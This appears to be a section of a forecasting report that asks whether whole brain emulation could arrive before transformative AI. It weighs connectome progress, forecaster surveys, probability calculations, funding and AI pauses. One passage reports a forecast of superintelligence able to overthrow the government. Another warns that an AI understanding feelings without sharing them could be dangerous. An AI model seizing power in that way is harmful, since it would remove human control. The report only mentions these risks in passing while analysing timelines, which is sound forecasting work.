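In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of the female fly's 139,255 brain neurons controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it cannot form memories.

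Researchers at Janelia, an American research campus, went further in connecting a fly's nervous system to its body. Xu (2026) reported in China Science Daily that they had linked 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control them, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team directed the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards made it turn.

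This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone, because the model also reproduced some of the neural activity behind the movement. But it covers one kind of movement and doesn't show that the rest of the model's brain works like a fly's.

The male fly map also inspired many online demonstrations of virtual flies that seemed to play video games. 新智元 reports that one graduate student, working with GPT-6 Astra, had a fly moving around in Minecraft two days after the map came out. Mineault examined the code where it was available and found that most of these projects did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible AI controller that produced most of the behavior.

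Fish may soon provide a better test of whether structure predicts activity. The team that recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish has also scanned its brain, in a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons wrote that the team was still proofreading the wiring map and expected to finish in 2026. Modellers could then compare wiring with activity across almost an entire vertebrate brain.

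The Allen Institute describes a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, about 0.3% of the animal's brain. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

On that schedule, a mouse emulation before 2040 would have to follow within a few years of the first complete map. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and the female fly's for two, but have not yet turned either into a full emulation.

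## Which arrives first on present trends

Most people who made forecasts in 2026 expect transformative AI well before the late 2040s, the earliest date the roadmaps give for a human brain emulation. Combining the 2014 emulation forecast with an early AI forecast gives about a 5% chance that emulation comes first. With a late AI forecast, the chance is about 35%. Forecasters asked directly about the order gave emulation between a 0.5% and 3% chance of coming first.

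### Forecasts for transformative AI

The narrowest milestone that forecasters use in place of transformative AI is AI that can take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI.

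A broader milestone is AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why it works.

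In 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that the first general AI system would be announced in November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave later dates. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

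Full automation is more demanding because it includes physical work. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says his median estimate for it is 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

A few forecasters have bet on economic effects, which are closer to the definition of transformative AI used here. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so presumably his side thinks it is and Moll and Ho think it isn't.

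Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date for transformative AI. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine when society is transformed. In their view, AI could pass an expert-level test many years before its effects resemble those of the industrial revolution.

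### Direct forecasts of the order

Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* asks whether emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. To count, the emulated human must be "functioning, lasting, sane", be based on direct simulation of the brain's wiring, and come before any other digital system that matches people on most core mental abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer. The forecast is therefore mostly conditional on one of them arriving fairly soon, which favours AI.

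| Question | Chance that emulation comes first | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? (2025) | 1% | 434 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? (2026) | 0.5% | 92 |
| Will Robin Hanson win a bet that emulations come before other AGI? (2024) | 3% | 71 |

The first figure comes from the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, which has been open since 2016. The third comes from *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a forecasting question that Barnett wrote.

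Hanson has a similar bet with Joshua Fox, but it depends on which kind of AGI dominates when non-biological minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary people do. Hanson could win even if emulations don't arrive first, as long as they spread faster than other AI systems. If he wins, Fox owes him whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund is worth by then.

Daniel Eth, who co-wrote one of the 2014 emulation forecasts, also puts the chance that emulation precedes other AGI at about 3%, though he used to be much more optimistic. He gave the estimate in a comment on a play-money prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* The market itself gave a 38% chance of an upload if no other human-level AI exists by then. Very few people traded in it, but the contrast with the table illustrates how someone can think emulation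 fairly likely by 2053 without AGI and still give it almost no chance of coming first, because they expect AGI much sooner.

### Combining two uncertain dates

We can also estimate the order from separate forecasts for emulation and AI. The method is to divide the future into periods, multiply the chance that emulation arrives in each one by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, and add the results:

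P(emulation first) = Σ P(emulation arrives in period t) × P(no transformative AI by t)

The table's emulation figures come from the successful runs of the current version of Sandberg's model. About 15% of these runs finish between 2080 and 2100, and about 10% finish later. For each period, the table uses the chance that AI has not arrived by the middle of the period. For the first period, the middle is set at 2035 because emulation before 2030 is very unlikely in the model.

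The early AI forecast is from Metaculus. It doesn't specify how the last 25% is spread after October 2036, so the calculation assumes that the chance of AI still being absent halves every ten years after that date. The late forecast is the expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its quartiles apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the calculation multiplies their probabilities by 80%, the chance that it does. That gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The calculation assumes that AGI never arrives in the remaining 20% of cases, and draws straight lines between the known points in both forecasts.

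| Emulation arrives | Chance | No AI yet (early forecast) | Product | No AI yet (late forecast) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 32% | 0.8% | 86% | 2.1% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 13% | 2.9% | 66% | 14.9% |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 6% | 1.5% | 49% | 12.3% |
| 2064–2080 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 36% | 9.0% |
| 2080–2100 | 15% | 1% | 0.2% | 26% | 3.9% |
| After 2100 | 10% | Near 0 | Near 0 | 20% | 2.0% |
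| Total | 100% | | 6% | | 44% |

These totals assume that emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of the model's runs it never does, and including those runs lowers the totals to about 5% and 35%.

These estimates depend heavily on the probability that AI arrives very late or never. If the latest 25% of the early forecast's probability were instead assigned to AI never arriving, the chance of emulation coming first would rise from 5% to 20%. Under the late forecast, that chance is 35%, and nearly half of it comes from scenarios with no AGI this century, where there is no time limit on developing emulation.

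The version of the emulation model matters less. The older version, with a median of 2059, has earlier dates but more runs that never reach emulation, so it gives about 4% and 24%. The version with a median of 2115 gives under 1% and about 20%.

The calculation also assumes that the two dates are independent, which is unlikely. If AI came late because computing stopped getting cheaper, emulation would probably be late too, since computing is the last technology to arrive in most of Sandberg's successful runs. If AI came early, it might speed up neuroscience, so many of the earliest emulations would be built with AI's help and therefore come second. Both effects make emulation less likely to come first than calculated. A deliberate pause in AI development would have the opposite effect.

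In 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a 25% chance of emulation by January 2042. Even if all of that 25% fell after mid-2036, combining these dates with the platform's AGI forecast, as if the two were independent, would give emulation about a 7% chance of coming first. Yet when asked directly, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at only 0.5% to 3%. Some of the gap may be inconsistency, since the groups of forecasters differ, but we would also expect a gap if many of them think emulation will come early only with AGI's help.

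Their answers about the years after AGI fit this explanation. In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* gave a 1.5% chance. By 2026 they gave 4.5%, nine times the chance they gave to uploading before AGI.

The late result of 35% is probably too high for another reason. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, before the results in mathematics and the METR report that changed other forecasters' minds. It asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

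Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short test, and forecasters who are wrong about the next benchmark may still be right about 2050. But this record is a reason to give the early forecast more weight than the late one.

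### Could a rougher emulation arrive in time?

The targets for low-fidelity emulation are closer, so recordings have a better chance of reaching some of them before transformative AI arrives. The next table gives the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the projected dates for several data targets from earlier in the report. Each pair of percentages gives the probability for the fast date, then the slow one, and most are rounded to the nearest 5%.

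| Data target | Projected dates | No AI yet (early forecast) | No AI yet (late forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG model, corrected figure | 2028–2042 | 70% to 15% | 95% to 75% |
| Mouse sample plus wiring map, low estimate | 2029–2032 | 65% to 45% | 95% to 90% |
| Mouse sample plus wiring map, high estimate | 2053–2082 | Under 10% | 55% to 30% |
| Human sample plus wiring map, low estimate | 2081–2138 | About 1% or less | 30% to 20% |

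The EEG dataset is the only human target that recordings could plausibly reach before 2030, the early forecast's median. Even at the slow rate, they would reach it by 2050, the late forecast's median. Recordings would also reach the low mouse target before 2050, but a model of a mouse cannot compete with a general AI system or help people supervise one. They would reach the human sample target decades after both medians.

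Projects that use brain data to adjust an ordinary language model could start with existing datasets. They don't have to beat conventional AI, because their product would be a conventional AI system.

Having enough data is only the first step towards a working human-like model. Neuroscientists already have the few hours of recordings needed to predict how neurons in one visual area respond to pictures, but the resulting model covers only that area's responses. Similarly, a network trained on 11 million hours of EEG might predict scalp signals very well and still be unable to reason or remember anything.

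Builders would also have to turn the data into a model and test it. If the dataset were ready in 2028 and this work took five years, the chance of finishing before transformative AI, on the early forecast, would fall from 70% to about 40%, even if the method worked perfectly. The recordings for the low mouse target might be ready by 2029, but the US programme to map a mouse brain plans to have only the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

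Work on small animals shows how long this last stage can take. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons writes that a viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model includes all of these, even for the worm, whose wiring researchers mapped 40 years ago.

### How late would AI have to be?

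The case for a long wait starts with doubts about AI automating its own improvement. Many early forecasts depend on a software-only singularity, in which each gain in how efficiently AI systems use a fixed supply of chips leads to further gains. This feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement to produce a decade of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Without such feedback, progress depends more on chips and spending, and AI companies can't keep increasing their spending fourfold a year for much longer.

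A second argument is that AI may be improving fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train a model on millions of them. Much valuable work has no such answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in AI performance between the two kinds of task. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this gap lasts, AI could keep solving famous mathematical problems without being able to run a research programme or a business.

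Putting a capable system to use also takes time. Even if AI designs a new drug in a day, clinical trials take years. Factories, hospitals and courts have to reorganise their work and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and physical jobs need robots to be built. The industrial revolution took decades to spread, so transformative AI in this sense could come long after AI matches human experts.

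Together these arguments make a date in the 2040s or later reasonable for transformative AI, but emulation would need a longer delay to have an even chance of arriving first. If transformative AI arrived in 2040, Erdil's median, emulation would have about a 2% chance of arriving first. For an even chance, transformative AI would have to arrive no earlier than about 2072, when Sandberg's current model reaches 50% with unsuccessful runs included. In the older version of the model, emulation arrives in only 49% of runs, so no delay would give it an even chance.

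The table gives the same comparison for individual emulation dates. Each row shows how much later than the two medians AI would have to arrive for emulation to come first, and how likely that delay is under the early and late forecasts.

| Emulation date to beat | Years after the Metaculus median (2030) | Years after Erdil's median (2040) | Chance AI is later (early forecast) | Chance AI is later (late forecast) |
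|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons's optimistic date, about 2048 | 18 | 8 | 10% | 65% |
| A quarter of Sandberg's successful runs, 2053 | 23 | 13 | Under 10% | 55% |
| Half of the successful runs, 2064 | 34 | 24 | Under 5% | 40% |
| Complete human recording at the fast rate, 2075 | 45 | 35 | Under 5% | 35% |
| Late end of Schons's error bars, about 2097 | 67 | 57 | Under 1% | 20% |

Only Schons's optimistic date is within a decade of Erdil's median, and it requires nearly everything in emulation research to go well. The 2075 row also understates the time needed for emulation, because a complete recording would still have to be turned into a model.

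Slow adoption helps emulation less than the table suggests. The organisations and regulators that delay AI's effects would also delay brain implants, large scanning facilities and experiments on people. Those hoping that emulation will make AI safer also need it before AI systems become dangerous, which could happen long before they transform the economy. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the danger comes anywhere near that soon, a slow economic transformation afterwards would not give emulation more time to prevent it.

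## Whether money, AI help or a pause could change the order

The estimates in the last section mostly assume that emulation research stays small and AI companies keep developing AI. Emulation would be more likely to come first if funders spent far more on it, if AI took over much of the research, or if governments halted AI development for long enough.

### What more money could buy

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or at most about 5,000 including overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They estimate that global funding for basic neuroscience has been roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread across many small academic grants.

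The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes a guess that emulation itself receives only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* names the memo's author as djbinder, a user of the LessWrong forum. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, the three projects that won the participants' vote received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

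In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues list what larger budgets could pay for:

| Budget | Examples of projects |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Recording and then scanning 5 to 20 individual insects |
| $100 million or more | An insect-scale emulation, or a first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion or more | A mouse emulation, or partial human connectomes |
| $10 billion or more | An international coalition to emulate a human brain, in about a decade or more |

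Ten billion dollars is hundreds of times the field's current annual spending, by djbinder's estimate, but Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in one quarter of 2026. The money exists, but it is harder to say how much time it could save.

Extra resources would save the most time on work that many machines can do side by side. With twelve times as many microscopes, researchers could finish a year's scanning in a month. Other steps take a fixed time. Preparing brain tissue chemically takes several weeks, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them in experiments. Researchers would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before a person, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for anything they had missed.

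Low-fidelity emulation from brain implants also takes a minimum amount of time, because each participant needs surgery first and recording a year of someone's life takes a year.

The field would also struggle to spend a large sum quickly. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $1 billion would employ 4,000 people for a year, eight times as many as now work directly on emulation. The new researchers would have to come from other fields and learn techniques that take years or decades of practice, according to Schons in Asimov Press. For this reason, djbinder expects $1 billion to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. According to the 2023 workshop report, universities also tend to sideline risky projects, and the billion-dollar Human Brain Project damaged the field's credibility. Zanichelli's team recommends start-ups and focused research organisations, which are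 teams set up to build one tool or dataset.

If extra funding did bring every date in Sandberg's model forward by ten years, the method in the last section gives a rise in the chance that emulation comes first from about 5% to 9% with the early AI forecast, and from 35% to 44% with the late one. AI would still be more likely to come first under both forecasts. The few runs that would then finish before 2030 are counted here as finishing in the mid-2030s.

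*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) argues for spending the money anyway. It starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will probably arrive this decade or else take much longer, because companies can't keep scaling up so fast. If the scaling ends without AGI, emulation researchers could have decades to catch up, and they would make better use of that time if funders had already built up the field.

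### Plans built around a deadline

At the 2023 workshop, the researcher David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading a human brain if AGI is ten years away. Dalrymple described it as the first concrete plan that, with unlimited funding, might produce human uploads before 2040.

Under the plan, researchers would record activity in slices of human brain and in organoids, which are small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They would then scan the same tissue and train a model to predict its activity from its structure. Finally, they would scan a whole preserved brain and use the model to predict how its neurons would behave. Slow growth in the number of neurons recorded would barely affect the plan, because it does not require recording a whole living brain.

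In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion that takes its title from Dalrymple's online name, the cost of the scan comes from this calculation:

1. The human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction increases this to 1.9 cubic metres.
3. One light microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so it would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds.
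4. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
5. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

That is 6 million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the memo's estimate for a similar method. Most of the difference comes from the memo's assumption of much faster microscopes. Microscopes could also get cheaper. If the price fell by 20% each time the number built doubled, the last ones would cost 1.4% as much as the first.

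X-ray imaging could be cheaper. A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-ray beams, can image tissue much faster than a light microscope. By the discussion's estimate, 300 beamlines costing $10 million each could scan a brain in ten years, for $3 billion. Logan Collins, who is developing the method, told the 2023 workshop that a single optimised beamline might do it in about a year, which is about 3,000 times less beamline time. A factor of about 20 comes from his assumption that the tissue is expanded only fourfold, and the remaining factor of about 150 comes mostly from assuming faster imaging.

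However, X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein at once. Proteins in a neuron's membrane control how it responds to signals, and Dalrymple estimated about a 70% chance that identifying them would be a serious obstacle. If researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses, they could use the X-ray method for the full scan. To test whether they can, they would first have to measure the proteins in samples from every brain area.

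Another worry in the discussion is that an upload whose synapses do not change might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

About 60 people attended a second Foresight workshop in May 2024. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports their estimates of what each approach would cost and how long it would take. The next table shows when these projects would finish if they started in January 2027, and the chance, to the nearest 5%, that transformative AI would not have arrived by then.

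| Project | Cost | Years | Finish | No AI yet (early forecast) | No AI yet (late forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity human emulation, main estimate | $1–2 billion | 7 | 2034 | 35% | 90% |
| Low-fidelity human emulation, working group's upper estimate | Not given | 20 | 2047 | 10% | 65% |
| High-fidelity human emulation | $2–4 billion | 10 | 2037 | 25% | 85% |
| Dalrymple's microscope scan alone | $120 billion | 10 | 2037 | 25% | 85% |

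The seven-year estimate gives emulation its best chance of arriving before transformative AI, but it has little support. Rao describes the figures as speculative and notes that participants did not all agree on them. The report's estimates for a low-fidelity mouse emulation alone range from $5 million to over $20 million. The high-fidelity estimate may also be too short, because the workshop allowed ten years for research and about five for construction. If construction could not start until the research was finished, the project would end in 2042.

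Some of the optimism about low-fidelity emulation comes from how its supporters count data. Mineault told the workshop that nearly enough data might already exist, because a million hours of neural recordings correspond to about a trillion tokens. That is about 280 tokens per second of recording, whereas the scalp EEG proposal assumed 3. The open archives that Mineault and colleagues later surveyed held only about 100,000 hours.

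Speakers at such meetings have given overconfident dates before. In 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome argued that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years, with a scan that would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, no one has mapped even a whole mouse brain.

### How far AI could speed up the research

Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts these gains will multiply across the whole project. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. Equipment is expensive, and experiments on human tissue raise ethical questions. New findings could also add work, for example by showing that modellers need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few.

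As an invented example, suppose a human emulation needs 22 more years of work, half of it on computers and half in laboratories. If AI speeds up the computer-based work tenfold, the total falls to about 12 years. Even if AI made that half instantaneous, the project would take 11 years.

Participants in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan ranked the steps by how soon AI could speed them up. They put analysing images first, because AI had been helping with that since 2017, followed by modelling how neurons behave, getting more data from each microscope image, designing the microscopes, and finally manufacturing and repairing a huge fleet of them. They also expected AI to have trouble working out what a failed model was missing, because the fault could lie in the simulation, the scan, the experiment or some part of biology that no one had measured.

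AI explains only part of the recent progress in brain mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome could take 17 years. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five. He credits Google's AI tracing program, but also expansion microscopy and protein labels, which came from laboratory chemistry and biology.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that AI will speed up biology far more. He predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, large numbers of equally skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries much more often. But he doubts that AI could fit 100 years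 of progress into one year.

A tenfold speed-up of every step would cut a 22-year project to a little over two years, and the 50-year wait for a complete human recording to five. Schons objects that the laboratory steps won't speed up like this, and the fixed waiting times for tissue and cells support his objection.

The two views may still be compatible, because Amodei is predicting what happens after powerful AI exists. An AI system that can do ten years of neuroscience in one year is probably already transformative, or close to it. Its help would shorten the gap between AGI and emulation, but emulation would still come later.

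To change the order, weaker AI systems would have to speed up neuroscience for many years without leading to AGI. In the invented example, a 12-year project starting in 2027 would finish in 2039. The early forecast gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, and the late forecast gives 80%.

### How soon emulation could follow AGI

The memo gives the most detailed estimate of how long emulation would take once AGI exists. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped extensively with the writing and mostly wrote the appendices that contain many of the cost estimates.

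According to djbinder, superintelligent AI would make tracing neurons almost free and design better experiments, so the remaining work would be mainly physical. The first step, which djbinder calls functionalization, is learning the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. A human scan would be useless without those rules, so the steps have to happen largely in order.

| Step | Months | Main source of delay |
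|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | 3–12 | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 | Each new attempt takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | Tissue preparation, then imaging |
| Total | 7–20 | |

The memo's most optimistic total, rounded, is six months. That would require simulations to replace most experiments, everything to work the first time, and about $10 billion of spending on equipment. According to the memo, more than a year is more realistic, and a cautious team might want to test monkeys as well.

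It also argues that even a superintelligence is unlikely to find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The wiring of a human brain amounts to petabytes of information, in features about 15 nanometres wide spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. No known method can extract that much detail from a living brain without damaging it.

Next, djbinder estimates how much time $100 million spent before AGI would save afterwards. The method is to estimate how many months the whole field's work would save, then credit the new money with those months in proportion to its share of total spending.

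| AGI arrives in | Other spending by then | Months saved by the whole field | Share from the extra $100 million | Months saved by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 3% | 0.1 |

The gain is at most about nine days, because djbinder expects AGI to redo most earlier work and because learning the rules, the expected bottleneck, supposedly needs AI that is already close to AGI. Spending ten times as much would save only half a month.

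The figures for months saved by the whole field are guesses, and everything else in the table depends on them. The claim that learning the rules has to wait for near-AGI is also hard to reconcile with the memo's appendix, where a million of the necessary measurements cost about $100 million using existing incubators and microscopes. Researchers could start those experiments now, as Dalrymple proposed to do with organoids. If they cut the first step from twelve months to six, they would save 20 times as much time as the table shows.

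The calculation also leaves out scenarios in which emulation arrives before AGI. These are unlikely under the early forecast, but early funding could matter most in them.

Sources also disagree about whether spending would do harm. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that partial progress would speed up AI. The memo estimates that $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day, assuming neuroscience now contributes very little to AI progress. That estimate would be much too low if brain research revealed an important principle that AI developers had missed.

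### What a pause would change

djbinder expects emulations to arrive too late to compete with AI, so the memo's best case for early funding assumes a global moratorium on AI development that gives emulation time to catch up. In that scenario, finishing earlier helps only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed before the emulation was ready.

Suppose that a pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and that extra funding lets builders finish in month T instead of Δ months later. The funding makes the difference if the pause lasts until month T but collapses within the next Δ months. The probability of this is

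gain = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

The memo uses T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months. The average length of the pause is 1/h, which gives these results:

| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The gain is largest when the average pause is as long as the project, because a short pause usually ends before either finishing date and a long one usually outlasts both. Even at that length, the gain is under 1%.

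Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, djbinder uses a gain of 0.3%. The memo assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that countries would agree to a pause if they were, and a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of an existential catastrophe from having emulations in time. Multiplying these figures implies that spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. If the two 10% chances were each 30% and the gain were 0.9%, the result would be 27 times higher, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the spending is worthwhile.

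The gain depends most directly on how much time the money saves. If the pause lasts 12 months on average, cutting the project from 12 months to 6 would raise the chance of finishing in time from 37% to 61%.

The calculation also assumes that AGI already exists and that builders can use it during the pause. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, builders would not have that help. Schons's optimistic date is about 22 years away. A pause with a constant risk of collapse would need an average length of about 32 years to have an even chance of lasting that long, compared with about 17 months for a 12-month project.

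Early funding could be worth much more in such a pause, because it might shorten the project by years. If the average pause lasted ten years, cutting the project from 22 years to 12 would raise the chance of finishing in time from 11% to 30%.

A pause would also free computer chips for emulation. According to the memo, the world will probably have the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, 1% of them could run about 20 emulations at once. If a pause made half of them available, 1,000 could run. Emulations would still be expensive, but they would no longer compete with AI systems that were improving every month.

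The first emulations might not be trustworthy enough to use this way. Scanning would kill the volunteer, at least temporarily, and researchers would need to be confident that the copy's judgement would stay sound for months. The memo also notes that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary human life.

### Using brain data without winning the race

Some researchers want to use brain data to improve conventional AI without waiting for a finished emulation. In 2023 Dalrymple and Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI alignment, were seeking funds to test whether human brain data could make a language model better at predicting text and closer to human preferences. The 2023 workshop report suggests that brain research could provide new feedback for models that developers already train on people's ratings.

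A working group at the 2024 workshop proposed using principles from neuroscience, instead of brain recordings, to build AI agents that model their own attention and have needs they must keep satisfied. The group would then test whether these agents avoid harming others. It estimated that the work would take three years and need $1 million to start. Diogo de Lucena of the company AE Studio reported that networks trained to model themselves became simpler, which could make them easier for other agents to predict. That result does not show that the networks would treat people better, and the workshop report warns that an AI that understood feelings without sharing them could be dangerous.

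Wiring maps might help too. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio suggested using them to study the circuits behind social instincts. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees with the essay but makes an exception for whole-brain wiring maps, and is especially enthusiastic about some mapping projects as a way to reduce risks from AI.

According to the memo, neuroscience could reveal how brains form values long before anyone completes an emulation, but language models already learn a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can study living people much more cheaply. Brain data would therefore have to add something that neither source provides before AI companies settle how they train their most capable systems. A three-year project that began in 2027 would end in 2030, the early forecast's median year for AGI.
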